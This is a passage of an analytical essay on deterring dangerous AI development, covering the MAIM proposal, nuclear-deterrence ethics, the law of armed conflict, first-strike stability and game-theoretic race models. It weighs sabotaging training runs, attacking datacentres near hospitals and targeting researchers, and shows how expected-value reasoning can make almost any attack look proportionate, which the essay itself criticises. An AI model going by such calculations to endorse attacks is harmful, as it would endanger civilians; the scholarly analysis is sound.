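The top rung of the MAIM ladder combines large-scale attacks on many datacentres with threats against "non-AI-related assets". An attack on a port or a naval base, for example, would not count as a maiming attack. Hendrycks and colleagues reserve such broader hostilities for dire circumstances. Yet they also suggest that if a rival buries its datacentres to protect them, states could threaten non-AI assets long before the project goes online. Such a threat might therefore come at the start of a dispute, before anyone had tried sabotage.

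David Abecassis argues in an essay for MIRI that MAIM would have to rely on such threats because sabotage only delays AI projects. Developers track a model's performance closely during training, so they would probably notice interference and could then go back to an earlier saved version. An attack on the hardware would have to spread across different kinds of machines run by different organisations, and operators could switch off the power before the attack reached most of them. He notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only 11 percent of the centrifuges it could have.

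Abecassis also draws on tabletop exercises, in which players act out a crisis between the United States and China. The two sides often sabotaged each other covertly, and both continued developing AI more slowly. He had not come across a case in which espionage, cyberattacks or even missile strikes stopped AI development. He admits that the sample is small, and such games are weak evidence anyway, since the people who design and run them decide how well sabotage works. But they do show that if each side delays the other by six months, neither falls behind the other.

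If sabotage cannot make the project fail, deterrence by denial is too weak to stop a government that expects an enormous prize. The deterring state then has to threaten other harm as well, which is deterrence by punishment. Using the invented numbers from earlier, suppose sabotage raises the racer's costs from 5 to 30 but the racer still wins a prize of 100. Racing is still worth 70, so the deterring state must threaten further harm greater than 70, and the racer must be certain of suffering it. With a prize of 10,000, the harm must exceed 9,970. Losing a war might be that bad, but losing some datacentres probably would not be.

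Abecassis identifies a second way to reach the same result. *Superintelligence Strategy* proposes using the threat of a maiming attack to make rivals accept inspection. But a state needs to see inside a rival's project to know when to carry out the threat, and it cannot see inside until the rival has accepted inspection. To get around this, it might threaten things with no clear connection to dangerous AI. Abecassis thinks this would be unprecedented, and that states would have good reason to resist what amounts to blackmail. Spies may learn enough to start the process without such a threat, but the less they learn, the more tempting it becomes.

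Abecassis worries that punishment is usually more escalatory than credible denial. He would rather draw the line earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the concentration of computing power in datacentres, where rivals can see a violation and have time to stop it. This would make denial more reliable, but it would also move the targets from sealed training sites towards chip factories and large datacentres in general, where an attack does more damage to the economy. He acknowledges part of this harm when he says his approach would delay some of AI's benefits.

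Hendrycks and his co-authors answer that graduated steps of escalation, known to both sides in advance, can keep a conflict confined to AI projects. They also want states to develop more ways of attacking AI projects through software, to reduce the need for missiles, and to use inspections to tell dangerous projects from everyday AI services. Hendrycks and Khoja think the lower steps also serve as warnings, which give a racing state a chance to negotiate before the next step.

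Kissinger made a similar bet on limited nuclear options. At a meeting in August 1973, according to Burr, he predicted that the Soviets would "be looking for excuses not to escalate", while the CIA director William Colby warned that they might escalate through misunderstanding. General John Meyer, who commanded America's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles, doubted that Moscow would regard an attack with more than a few missiles as limited. The MAIM ladder has a better chance of working because it starts with spying and deniable sabotage, which states already carry out against each other without going to war, though that advantage shrinks once missiles hit datacentres.

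Even if the steps of escalation are clear, the last one must still be frightening, because the lower steps serve as warnings partly by suggesting that worse will follow. If its rival has credibly promised to target only AI, the racing state knows the worst that can happen, and Abecassis argues that this may be only a delay. A government content with delay could accept that limit. Hendrycks and colleagues want to postpone superintelligence for some years, and repeated sabotage might achieve that without any threat to ports or power grids. But a government that wants its rival to give up the attempt will find it much harder to promise that only AI projects are at risk.

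## The morality of threatening cities and of threatening AI facilities

A government that considers threatening targets beyond AI projects faces a moral question as well as a strategic one. Philosophers debated the nuclear version of this question for much of the Cold War. Most people believe that killing millions of civilians in revenge would be wrong. Yet the United States and the Soviet Union each prepared to do it, and those preparations may be part of why neither did.

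### The argument against nuclear deterrence

McMahan (1985), in *Deterrence and Deontology*, sets out the most familiar moral argument against nuclear deterrence as three claims:

1. It would be wrong to use nuclear weapons in the ways that a state must threaten to use them if it wants to deter.
2. It is wrong to intend, even conditionally, to do what it would be wrong to do.
3. A credible nuclear deterrent requires a conditional intention to use the weapons in those ways.

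If all three are true, nuclear deterrence is wrong even if nobody ever fires a weapon. The paradox is that deterrence may also be the only way to prevent a nuclear attack.

The claim that using nuclear weapons would be wrong rests on two traditional tests for fighting justly. Proportionality requires an attack's expected good to outweigh its likely harm, and discrimination forbids intentionally killing noncombatants. A strike meant to punish a city plainly fails the second test. McMahan allowed that a limited strike on a remote military installation might pass both, but he thought that deterrence ultimately relied on attacks that would either kill too many people or risk escalating until they did.

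A private case makes the claim about intentions more plausible. Kavka (1978), in *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence*, imagined a man who resolves to kill his neighbour if the neighbour insults him again. The neighbour happens not to insult him, yet the man seems as bad, or nearly as bad, as if he had been insulted and had killed him.

Defenders of deterrence have sometimes replied that leaders may be bluffing, or may not have decided what they would do. McMahan answered that we can't infer anything about an actual policy from the mere possibility of a bluff, and he saw no sign that moral scruples had led Ronald Reagan to bluff. Many other people would also have to know about the bluff. Walzer (1977), in *Just and Unjust Wars*, pointed to the thousands of men whom the United States had drilled to obey a launch order instantly. McMahan opposed nuclear deterrence, but he thought the argument these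 defenders were answering was a bad one.

### Kavka's three paradoxes

The American philosopher Kavka defined a "special deterrent situation" as one in which a defender correctly believes four things. First, to prevent an extremely harmful and unjust act, he probably has to intend to harm innocent people if the act occurs. Second, this intention would very likely deter the act. Third, the harm he threatens is very large, but roughly equal to or smaller than the harm he hopes to prevent. Fourth, if deterrence failed, he would have conclusive moral reasons not to carry out the threat.

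Kavka imagines a superpower that fears its rival's spies would expose a bluff. If the rival destroyed it in a surprise attack, retaliation would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's economic recovery and perhaps add enough fallout to end the human race.

Kavka argued that this superpower should nevertheless form the intention. He assumed that when an enormous amount is at stake, people should do whatever has the best expected consequences, then narrowed the assumption to a version he thought even most opponents of utilitarianism could accept. That version applies only when acting would prevent great harm, people would probably suffer serious injustice otherwise, and acting carries at most a small risk of doing something inherently evil, such as deliberately killing the innocent.

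Kavka argued that it can be right to form an intention even though carrying it out would be wrong. We usually judge an intention by the act it leads to, he explained, because it has few other effects. But a deterrent intention also changes what someone else does. If it works, the rival never attacks and there is never an occasion to retaliate. A leader may therefore strongly want to have the intention without wanting to retaliate at all.

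The second paradox is that a rational and morally good leader cannot form the intention to retaliate, because he knows that he would have conclusive reasons not to do it. Kavka called him "a captive in the prison of his own virtue". A vengeful leader could form the intention, so in some situations only a worse person can do the right thing.

The good leader should therefore try to corrupt himself, perhaps by entering a re-education programme in the hope of coming to prefer revenge to the lives of innocent people. By the same reasoning, a leader who is already somewhat vengeful should avoid becoming a better person. A leader could also make the threat credible by handing the decision to someone more vengeful or to a machine programmed to retaliate. Walzer thought such a machine changed nothing morally, because its designers would still have planned and intended the killing.

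Kavka conceded that few real situations meet his definition, since bluffing often has a good chance of working. He thought nuclear deterrence might be an exception, because many strategists insisted that it worked only if the state really meant to retaliate.

### Ways out

Philosophers disagreed about whether it can be right to intend to retaliate if retaliating would be wrong. According to David Lewis (1984) in *Devil's Bargains and the Real World*, Anthony Kenny concluded that forming the intention is wrong, and David Gauthier that carrying it out is right. Lewis agreed with Kavka that forming the intention can be right even though carrying it out is wrong. He argued that this is not a contradiction, because forming an intention today and retaliating tomorrow are different acts.

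Kenny argued in *The Logic of Deterrence* (1985) that a country that carried out a nuclear massacre, even if it survived, would have destroyed its own claim to have values worth fighting for. In *Nuclear Deterrence, Morality and Realism* (1987), John Finnis, Joseph Boyle and Germain Grisez argued at length that the ban on intentionally killing innocent people has no exceptions, and that the Western powers should give up their deterrents even if the Soviet Union kept its own. They also denied that anyone could prove deterrence to be the lesser evil, because there is no common scale for weighing a massacre against the loss of a country's freedom. Their position is consistent, but a government that adopted it would have to expose its people to nuclear blackmail to avoid an intention it might never act on.

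In their 1983 pastoral letter, the American Catholic bishops gave nuclear deterrence a "strictly conditional acceptance" as a step towards disarmament, as Sagan recounts in *Just and Unjust Nuclear Deterrence*.

Paul Ramsey, a Protestant theologian, wanted to keep a deterrent without intending murder. He is best known for a comparison that Walzer quotes. In it, nobody dies on the roads one holiday weekend because every driver has discovered a baby tied to his front bumper. Ramsey thought this would be no way to regulate traffic, even though it worked, because it uses innocent lives as a mere means of restraining drivers.

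Ramsey compared nuclear deterrence to preventing reckless driving by tying babies to car bumpers, but Walzer thought the comparison missed what was wrong with deterrence. The babies would suffer terribly, while people under nuclear threat lead normal lives and rarely think about it. The drivers also don't intend to kill the babies, whereas a nuclear state is ready to kill civilians deliberately. Walzer instead imagined a government that tried to prevent murder by threatening to kill every murderer's family and friends. He argued that even if the threat worked and the police never killed anyone, we would not admire the officials who had pledged to carry it out.

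Ramsey's solution was to aim only at military targets. He argued that so many civilians would die as a side effect that the prospect would deter an aggressor without anyone intending their deaths. Walzer replied that a planner who relies on those deaths to deter can hardly disclaim responsibility for them. A strike on a missile base that would do only minor damage to civilians could play no part in Ramsey's strategy. Ramsey also argued that nuclear weapons can always hit cities, so an enemy will worry about its cities whatever the weapons' owner says. Walzer thought that people are responsible for the threats they rely on, even unspoken ones.

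Walzer argued that deterrence is immoral but that states may have to practise it anyway. He relied on the idea of a supreme emergency, a danger so terrible and so close that a political community may override the rules of war. He thought this might have excused Britain's bombing of German cities while it was fighting Hitler alone, but the excuse no longer applied by mid-1942, when Britain had powerful allies. Most of the Germans killed in the bombing died after that. Walzer thought that nuclear weapons have made supreme emergency permanent, and that leaders who practise deterrence must therefore look for ways to escape it and take risks to do so.

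An argument from supreme emergency is easy to abuse. A later essay, *Reflections on "Supreme Emergency"*, considers whether a country's enemies could use it too, and what must be at stake for it to apply. If a rival's superintelligence threatens national survival, as Hendrycks and colleagues believe, Washington and Beijing could each declare a supreme emergency over the other's research. Walzer's argument could then excuse acts far worse than sabotage.

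Lewis thought the paradox was real but that American nuclear policy was not an example of it. The paradox requires a leader who knows that retaliation would be useless. After a nuclear attack, a president would not know how many enemy missiles remained, how many Americans had survived, or whether destroying some of those missiles might save survivors. Lewis argued that a president who intended to retaliate only if, and only as far as, it was right would have all the deterrence he needed.

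Lewis described the forces that would suit this policy in "Finite Counterforce", which Claudia Mills abridged as *Buy like a MADman, use like a NUT* (Lewis, 1986). A "NUT", or nuclear use theorist, wants to threaten an enemy's weapons. Lewis would buy a small arsenal, as a believer in MAD would, but if deterrence failed he would use what was left of it against the enemy's remaining forces. He favoured accurate, low-yield warheads and would accept less effective attacks to spare civilians. He didn't worry that this would fail to deter, because he thought an enemy would be deterred without working out how the arsenal would be used, just as a sensible burglar stays away from a house with a tiger in it.

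Lewis's answer is the most promising, because it removes the intention to commit a massacre and keeps most of the protection. But it shares a weakness with Ramsey's, in that the enemy still holds back partly for fear that an angry president will burn its cities after all, just as the burglar stays away because the tiger might maul him. Lewis also admitted that attacks on missile fields near Moscow would kill vast numbers of people, even if fewer than attacks on cities.

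### Replacing the city with a datacentre

When the target is an AI facility, the claim that carrying out the threat would be wrong is the one most likely to fail. Kavka's definition requires that the threat be to harm innocent people and that there be conclusive moral reasons not to carry it out. Sabotaging a training run need not hurt anyone, and it stops or delays the project, whereas nuclear retaliation comes too late to prevent the attack. Lewis noted that no paradox arises if carrying out a threat would serve some genuine end. A good leader could therefore intend to sabotage a dangerous AI project without first corrupting himself, and a spy who discovered his real intentions would only make the threat more credible.

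The wrongness of nuclear retaliation was also a safeguard. Walzer believed that leaders doubted they would ever carry out their nuclear threats because the act would be so monstrous. When strategists proposed limited nuclear wars that would spare cities, he saw that a morally acceptable threat might tempt a government to carry it out whenever that seemed useful, instead of using it only to deter. This temptation is much stronger with malware. A government that wrongly suspects a laboratory of running a recursion may sabotage it as a precaution, because the worst result it can foresee is a financial loss for someone else.

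The paradox also returns when the threats go beyond AI. If sabotage is too weak to deter and a government also threatens to wreck its rival's power grid, it is again threatening innocent people with harm that it may have conclusive reasons not to inflict.

### An empty site, a hospital's datacentre and a researcher

An attack on an unstaffed datacentre in a desert that does nothing except train a dangerous AI could easily pass the test of discrimination, since there is nobody there to kill. The test of proportionality is harder to pass, because McMahan's point about escalation applies to conventional strikes too, and the owner of this datacentre has nuclear weapons. An attacker would have to weigh the danger of the AI against the risk of starting a war, and that risk is a strong reason to use malware rather than missiles.

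Real datacentres have technicians and guards, whom an attack could kill. Soldiers and philosophers often judge such attacks by the doctrine of double effect, which Catholic thinkers developed in the Middle Ages. It permits an attack that will foreseeably kill civilians if the attack is otherwise legitimate, if the attacker neither wants their deaths nor uses them as a means, and if the good achieved is great enough to justify the deaths. Walzer thought this too lenient and added that attackers must try to reduce the harm to civilians and accept some risk to themselves in doing so.

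Walzer's best example closely resembles an attack on an AI facility. During the Second World War, the Allies wanted to destroy a heavy-water plant at Vemork, in occupied Norway, to delay a German atomic bomb. British and Norwegian officials sent commandos instead of bombers because a raid was less likely to hurt civilians. The first attempt failed and thirty-four men died. The second, in 1943, destroyed the plant without casualties. The Germans later resumed production under tighter security, and American aircraft bombed the plant, killing twenty-two Norwegian civilians. Walzer thought that the doctrine of double effect could justify the bombing at that point, but that the Allies had been right to try commando raids first, even though they were more dangerous for the soldiers.

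An attacker who followed Walzer's rule might warn a datacentre's staff to leave, but the warning would also give the developer time to copy the model to another site. Sabotaging the training run through the developer's network would be slower and less certain than a missile strike, but it would put no technician in danger. On Walzer's view, the attacker should normally accept that uncertainty. An important difference from Vemork is that the Allies were already at war with Germany.

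Suppose the datacentre also runs the records and scheduling systems of several hospitals, so that some patients may die if it goes down. Double effect might excuse those deaths if the attacker wanted only to stop the training run and would have been just as pleased for the hospitals to have a perfect backup, but not if the attacker was counting on the hospital failures to frighten the government into giving way. The patients would then be hostages in the full sense, and the attacker would be making Ramsey's mistake of depending on deaths it claimed not to intend.

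Proportionality gives little protection here because the feared catastrophe is so large. Suppose the outage from an attack would kill 50 patients, and the attacker sees a one-in-a-million chance that the attack will save all eight billion people on Earth. In expectation, the attack saves 8,000 lives, so it appears proportionate despite the 50 deaths. Anyone who takes the risk of losing control of AI seriously can produce a similar calculation for almost any attack. Walzer complained that the idea of proportionality tends to fade away once people start working on it, and he was thinking of stakes smaller than human extinction. A demand for good evidence and a duty to choose the least harmful method would protect the patients better.

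An attack on researchers is much harder to justify. In his chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Karl Mueller, a political scientist at RAND, lists people ranging from AI researchers to investors among the possible targets of a preventive attack on AI, and assassination among the methods. Hendrycks and colleagues don't propose killing anyone, but their examples of covert sabotage include tampering by "extorted insiders", which would mean coercing individuals.

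Double effect cannot excuse an assassination, because the victim's death is the means of stopping the project. It is also hard to justify killing AI scientists on the ground that they knowingly help to build a weapon and so are not innocent. Walzer holds that civilians can become liable to attack by contributing to the fighting, but there is no fighting in a peacetime AI race, and an engineer at a commercial laboratory may have no idea that a foreign government regards the work as a bid for dominance.

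Killing researchers would also be least useful when the danger was greatest, because in an intelligence recursion, by definition, AI systems do the research. It would slow a project more at an earlier stage, when people were still essential and the project had not yet crossed the line. If such killings are wrong, Kavka's paradox applies to threatening them. A government could also hardly claim to need assassination, since it has so many other ways to disrupt an AI project.

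### What the law permits

The United Nations Charter allows states to use force against one another only with the Security Council's authorisation or in self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". Many governments also claim a right to act when an attack is imminent. Mueller notes that a pre-emptive war of this kind may be legal, while a preventive one usually is not. The Security Council unanimously condemned Israel's attack on the Osirak reactor.

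The dispute is over what "imminent" means. Some lawyers and officials argue that a state may strike when it has its last real chance to defend itself, even if the enemy's attack is still some way off. Superintelligence supports this view unusually well, because if its owner could disarm everyone else, a rival that waited for an attack to become imminent might have nothing left to defend itself with. But rising powers have often frightened their neighbours, and this rule would let each frightened government decide for itself when a competitor's research had become intolerable. Hendrycks and Khoja expect norms to change as officials grasp what superintelligence could do, and remark that MAD would have sounded absurd in 1930. They may be right, but a change in norms would not make governments' judgements about one another's laboratories more reliable.

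In the preface to the 2006 edition of *Just and Unjust Wars*, Walzer rejected preventive war but argued that preventive force short of war can be justified, because it lacks war's unpredictable and often catastrophic consequences. He had in mind the embargo, inspections and no-fly zones that contained Iraq between 1991 and 2003. Covert sabotage of a training run could plausibly count as force short of war, but a missile strike on a nuclear power could not. Walzer also confined this permission to brutal regimes that had already committed aggression or mass murder, whereas MAIM would apply to any state that attempted a recursion, whatever its record.

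Consent would avoid much of this difficulty. Hendrycks and colleagues briefly suggest "joint off-switches", which would let states disable AI projects together. A government that had agreed to such a switch could not easily call its use an act of aggression.

Once states are fighting, the law of armed conflict limits what they may attack, whoever started it. Many of the main rules are in Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty that China has joined. The United States has not, though it accepts many of the rules as binding custom. Under the protocol, an object is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action and destroying it offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. The protocol has no separate category for dual-use objects, so a datacentre that guides drones and also stores hospital records can be a lawful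 target, but the attacker must take the harm to civilians into account. If a datacentre's only military importance lies in weapons that an unfinished AI might invent, it is doubtful that destroying it offers a definite military advantage.

The legal rule on proportionality is usefully stricter than the philosophers' version because it counts only the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". An attack is unlawful if the expected harm to civilians would be excessive in relation to that advantage. A one-in-a-million chance of saving humanity is neither concrete nor direct, so an attacker could not use it to justify the deaths of 50 patients. Lawyers are less sure how far the attacker must count indirect harm, such as the death of a patient whose hospital loses its records a week later. They also disagree about whether data count as an "object", so it is unclear how these rules apply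 to malware that corrupts a model and damages nothing else.

Civilian scientists are protected from direct attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities. In its 2009 guidance, the International Committee of the Red Cross treated weapons research and design as generally too indirect to count as direct participation. A scientist who works inside a lawful target risks dying in an attack on it, but an attacker may not target the same scientist at home. Scientists who serve in the armed forces do not have this protection.

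### Deserts and cities

Hendrycks and colleagues advise governments to build large datacentres in remote areas, so that an attack would not endanger a city. They call this "city avoidance" and say that the superpowers followed the same principle with missile silos and command posts. But Lewis complained that the Soviet Union had done little to separate its missiles from its people, and even China's desert silos are upwind of Beijing. Remote siting should work better for datacentres, since a conventional missile produces no fallout, but it cannot protect hospitals that depend on a datacentre hundreds of miles away.

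Hendrycks and colleagues discuss siting as a way to limit the damage from attacks on AI projects, while Mueller discusses it as a way to discourage such attacks altogether. A state could threaten retaliation, but a rival may not believe that the state would risk a war over one damaged building. Mueller observes that states can make such threats more credible by placing the assets near civilians, because an attack would then seem more likely to lead to escalation. He mentions this as one technique among several and doesn't recommend it.

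People living beside such a datacentre would be hostages if the rival was willing to kill them. Their government would have more to lose by racing, much as if the rival were threatening the city itself. If the rival was unwilling to kill them, or feared retaliation, the residents would be a shield, and their government could race more safely.

The invented numbers from the earlier calculation show how this could happen. The prize is again worth 100 and the project costs 5. Suppose that an attack on a project in the desert would succeed 96 percent of the time and harm only the project. Racing is then worth −1, so the government stays out. In a city, a successful attack would also kill residents, which the government counts as a further loss of 100. But if the rival holds back so often that the chance of a successful attack falls to 40 percent, racing is worth 15, and the government has made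 racing worthwhile by putting its own people in danger.

Placing datacentres in cities can make civilians hostages again, but a government would do this only if it expected them to work as a shield. Walzer compared the babies tied to car bumpers in Ramsey's analogy to the civilians whom German officers forced to ride on military trains during the Franco-Prussian War to deter saboteurs. Both comparisons suit a city datacentre better than they suit nuclear deterrence, because the rival wants to hit the datacentre but not the people around it, and the government has placed it among them for that reason.

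Additional Protocol I forbids using civilians to shield a military target and requires states to avoid, as far as they can, placing such targets in or near densely populated areas. These rules would be hard to enforce against an AI developer, because a company can nearly always give an ordinary reason for building near a city, such as customers, staff or an existing power supply, and a commercial datacentre may not be a military target. Inspectors would learn more from where a government put its largest training sites when it had a free choice. A government that accepts MAIM has reason to build them in remote areas, while one that plans to race and fears an attack has reason to build them near civilians.

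## Why counterforce can tempt both sides to strike first

Aiming at weapons is easier to defend morally than aiming at people, but it can make war more likely. An accurate missile can destroy enemy missiles only while they are still in their silos, so its owner has a reason to fire first. The enemy knows this, so it has a reason to fire sooner. Strategists worked through this problem in the late 1950s. The problem also matters for AI because a maiming attack, too, is most useful when it comes early.

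### Wohlstetter's delicate balance

The RAND analyst Albert Wohlstetter argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that deterrence between two nuclear powers was possible but far from automatic. Many people in the 1950s assumed it was automatic. Wohlstetter thought Western commentators should have been counting the weapons a country would have left after a surprise attack, rather than the weapons it had before one.

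The journalist Richard Rovere, for example, had written that only an insane adventurer would attack a country with ten hydrogen bombs and ten obsolete bombers, even if the attacker had ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter replied that the bombers would have to survive the attack before they could retaliate. He estimated that each bomber would have about a one-in-a-million chance of surviving, even at a separate base in a very strong shelter.

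Albert Wohlstetter listed six hurdles, all of which a retaliatory force must clear. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the order to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get past the defences there, and destroy targets that may have shelters. If each weapon had an 80 percent chance of clearing each of the five wartime hurdles, only about a third of the weapons would destroy their targets.

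Wohlstetter described deterrence as a comparison of risks. If Soviet leaders were losing a war on their borders, facing revolts in Eastern Europe or expecting an American attack, a surprise attack could look less dangerous than waiting. The Soviet Union had lost more than 20 million people in the Second World War and recovered, so weak retaliation might not deter it. The submarines that McNamara counted in 1967 eased much of this worry because they passed Wohlstetter's test.

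### The burglar downstairs

Schelling (1958), in *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, asked whether fear of an attack can reinforce itself. He imagined going downstairs at night with a gun and meeting a burglar who also has one. Both would prefer that the burglar simply leave. But each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other expects him to.

Schelling turned the scene into a game. Each side gets 1 point if nobody attacks, 0.5 for a successful surprise attack, −0.5 for suffering one, and 0 if both attack at once. Each side also has a known chance of attacking when it shouldn't, through madness or by mistake. If that chance is the same for both, attacking becomes the better choice once it exceeds 50 percent. At 20 percent, waiting is worth 0.64 points on average and attacking 0.4, so both wait. At 80 percent, waiting is worth 0.04 and attacking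 0.1, so both attack.

Surprisingly, in this version, the endless guessing about what the other side thinks adds nothing to the danger. What matters is whether the basic chance of an attack is high enough to make somebody shoot, and both sides can work that out.

Schelling found that when two sides rely on imperfect warning systems, each side's fear of attack increases the other's, even if both are rational. A radar operator can mistake a bomber for a seagull, or a seagull for a bomber. A government that becomes more afraid of attack will accept weaker evidence that one is coming, which makes it more likely to retaliate against a false alarm. Its rival then has more to fear and lowers its own standard of evidence.

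He concluded from the analysis that a country may gain by paying to improve its enemy's warning system, or by visibly reducing its own ability to launch a surprise attack. He compared this to two business partners who distrust each other and keep separate padlocks on a shared vault. If one partner can't afford a padlock, the other should buy him one.

### Weapons that can only hurt people

The same reasoning led Schelling to reverse the usual view of which weapons are aggressive. He called a weapon that can hurt only people, and cannot damage the other side's striking force, "profoundly defensive". It gives its owner no reason to fire first, because the enemy can retaliate just as heavily afterwards. His ideal was a well-hidden, rather inaccurate missile carrying an extremely dirty bomb. The opposite extreme was a weapon that is good at finding and destroying enemy forces but too exposed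 to survive an attack. Its owner has to use it early or lose it, and the enemy has to strike early too because it knows this.

"Defensive" here refers only to the temptation to strike first. A government could still use the dirty bomb for blackmail, but Schelling said he was considering only surprise attack. The argument is sound within that limit, but it is uncomfortable because it means that the weapons that make a crisis safest are also the hardest to justify using.

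### One missile against several silos

Schelling also showed that larger arsenals can be safer. Suppose a country needs 100 surviving missiles to punish an attacker, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying the one it is aimed at. The attacker needs just over 200 missiles to push the country below that minimum if it starts with 200, but more than 2,400 if it starts with 800.

Missiles with several warheads change this calculation. In an invented example, two countries each have 100 missiles, all in silos, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying the silo it is aimed at. If every missile carries one warhead, a country that strikes first with all 100 missiles destroys 80 on average, leaving itself with none and its enemy with about 20.

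If every missile instead carries ten warheads, the attacker can fire 20 missiles and aim two warheads at each silo. A silo has a 4 percent chance of surviving both, so the victim keeps about 4 missiles and the attacker keeps 80. Each missile fired has destroyed nearly five. If the victim had struck first, it would have kept 80 instead. The two arsenals are still equal before the attack, but both governments now have a strong reason to strike first in a crisis. In the START II treaty of 1993, the United States and Russia agreed to give up land-based missiles with multiple warheads, though the treaty never took effect.

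### Putting a number on the temptation

Kent, DeValk and Thaler (1988), in *A Calculus of First-Strike Stability*, proposed judging nuclear forces by whether either superpower would see the other as having a motive to strike first in a crisis. They considered this more demanding than asking whether the forces deter. In 1989, Kent and Thaler developed the method into an index at RAND. For each side, they divided the cost of striking first by the cost of being struck first and retaliating, then multiplied the two ratios. An index near 1 means striking first brings little advantage, while one near 0 means it brings a great deal.

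A country's cost is the damage it suffers plus, with a lower weight, the damage it fails to inflict on its enemy. Suppose that this weight is 0.5 and that w warheads destroy a share 1 − e^(−w/100) of a society. In the ten-warhead example, a country that strikes first faces retaliation from 4 missiles, or 40 warheads, which destroy 33 percent of it. It can destroy practically all of its enemy with the 800 warheads it has left, so its cost is 0.33. If it waits and is struck first, it loses practically everything and destroys only 33 percent of its enemy, for a cost of 1 + 0.5 × 0.67, or about 1.34. The ratio of the cost of striking first to the cost of being struck first is about 0.25 for each side. The index is the product of the two sides' ratios, 0.25 × 0.25, or about 0.06.

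At a ratio of 0.25, a government trying to minimise its expected losses would strike first once it thought an enemy attack more than 25 percent likely. It would have no reason to strike if it expected no enemy attack, since it loses nothing in peace. If each country also had 200 warheads on submarines that nobody could find, the first striker would face 240 warheads in return and lose 91 percent of its society. The ratio would rise to 0.87 and the index to 0.76.

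The second part of the cost is debatable because it counts an undamaged enemy as a loss even after the war has achieved nothing. Leaving it out makes little difference here, raising the index in the first case only to 0.11. Multiplying the ratios is a more serious weakness, because it can hide the fact that only one side is tempted to strike first. If one country's ratio is 0.25 and the other's is 4, the index is 1, which looks perfect.

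Kent and Thaler (1990), in *First-Strike Stability and Strategic Defenses*, judged that the balance at the time was robust, but concluded that a nationwide missile defence on either side would generally weaken it. Such a defence works better against the warheads that survive a first strike than against a full arsenal. A defence that could stop 30 warheads would have almost no effect on an attack by 800 but would stop most of a retaliation by 40, so it would favour whoever struck first.

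### Why wrecking a project does not disarm its owner

Unlike a strike on a missile silo, a strike on an AI training run does not destroy a weapon that the victim could use to hit back. The victim still has its missiles, and the hackers who could sabotage the attacker's own project probably work elsewhere, for an intelligence service. They can still try to retaliate after the attack, though they may not be able to do so effectively.

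So neither side has to sabotage now for fear of losing the ability to do it later. If both projects end up wrecked whichever side moves first, a side is about as badly off going first as going second, and an index like Kent and Thaler's would be close to 1. The first attacker may gain some weeks while its rival works out what has happened, which could matter in a close race, but that is a much smaller advantage than 80 missiles against 4.

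The fear of being disarmed returns if a country relies on AI to carry out attacks. Suppose AI agents do most of a country's hacking and run in the same datacentres as its research. A rival that destroyed those datacentres would end the research and remove much of the country's ability to retaliate. The datacentres would resemble Schelling's exposed missiles, which are useful for attacking but unlikely to survive an attack. A government could reduce this danger by running its military AI away from its research datacentres.

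Separate datacentres would not help against a leader that was close to being able to block any later attack. Mazarr points out that a country which reached superintelligence before being attacked could stop its rival from carrying out the threat. The rival therefore has a deadline but doesn't know exactly when it falls, so it has a reason to act early. The leader, expecting this, has a reason to disable the rival's hackers or missiles first. The leader's approaching defence has the same effect as Kent and Thaler's missile shield, but it could be far more complete. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang designed MAIM for this situation, so their proposal faces the first-strike problem when it matters most.

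### The suicide region

The financial economist David Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, reached a bleaker conclusion about AI than about nuclear weapons. In his nuclear model, which he first posted in December 2025, a state chooses between striking and waiting. V is the value of victory, I is the cost of acting, D is the cost of a catastrophe, and π is the probability that a first strike destroys the enemy's arsenal before it can retaliate. A state that waits survives and gets zero. Striking pays only if πV − (1 − π)D − I is greater than zero, so V must exceed

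V* = (I + (1 − π)D)/π.

With I = 1 and D = 100, the prize must be worth more than 102 if the strike has an even chance of success, and more than 910 if the chance is 10 percent. The threshold rises as war becomes more destructive or retaliation more certain, so fear of catastrophe discourages a strike.

In Tan's AI race, acting means deploying a superhuman AI before the rival does, and neither state attacks the other. π is now the probability that the AI does what its makers intend. If it doesn't, both states lose D in the resulting catastrophe. If the race is purely winner-take-all, a state that deploys has an expected payoff of πV − (1 − π)D − I. A state that waits has an expected payoff of −(1 − π)D, because its rival deploys instead and runs the same risk for both of them. The catastrophe term is the same in both expressions, so deploying is better than waiting whenever V exceeds I/π,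 however large D is. With I = 1, that threshold is 2 at π = 0.5 and 10 at π = 0.1.

Tan calls the gap between the two thresholds the "suicide region". At π = 0.5, a state will deploy once the prize is worth more than 2, although deployment has a negative expected value until the prize is worth 102. If D rises from 100 to 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 1,002 while the lower one stays at 2, so a worse catastrophe widens the region without making states less willing to deploy.

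A government that trusts its own safety work more than its rival's is under even more pressure to deploy, a situation Tan calls the saviour's trap. If it gives itself a 50 percent chance of keeping control and its rival a 40 percent chance, with D still at 100, it would rather deploy even if the prize were worth nothing.

These results require two identical states that see the same prize and would suffer equally from a disaster. They depend mostly on a further assumption, that each state is certain its rival will deploy if it doesn't. If the rival would instead deploy with probability q, the threshold for deploying becomes (I + (1 − q)(1 − π)D)/π. With the same numbers and π = 0.5, the threshold is 2 when q is 1, 12 when q is 0.9, 52 when q is 0.5, and 102 when q is 0. The last figure is the nuclear threshold. Tan's two cases are thus the ends of a single scale, and a state's position on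 it depends on how much safety waiting offers.

That suggests a possible defense of MAIM against Tan's argument. If a state could reliably sabotage its rival's project, q would fall, waiting would become safer, and the size of the catastrophe would matter again. But if sabotage only delayed the rival, as Abecassis expects, q would stay close to 1 over any long period.

Tan proposes penalizing states for unsafe deployment and sharing the prize. If the loser were guaranteed half the prize, no state would gain by finishing first. He is less hopeful about monitoring alone, because a government that sees its rival is years away can be careful, but one that sees its rival about to finish may rush out an unsafe system.

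### RAND's models of the race

A RAND model gives more room for restraint. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) models two countries that simultaneously choose between a normal pace and a faster, riskier one. The country that develops artificial general intelligence (AGI) first gets A and the other gets B. If only one country speeds up, the slower one still has a probability x, below one half, of coming first. If either speeds up, both lose c because of the added risk of catastrophe.

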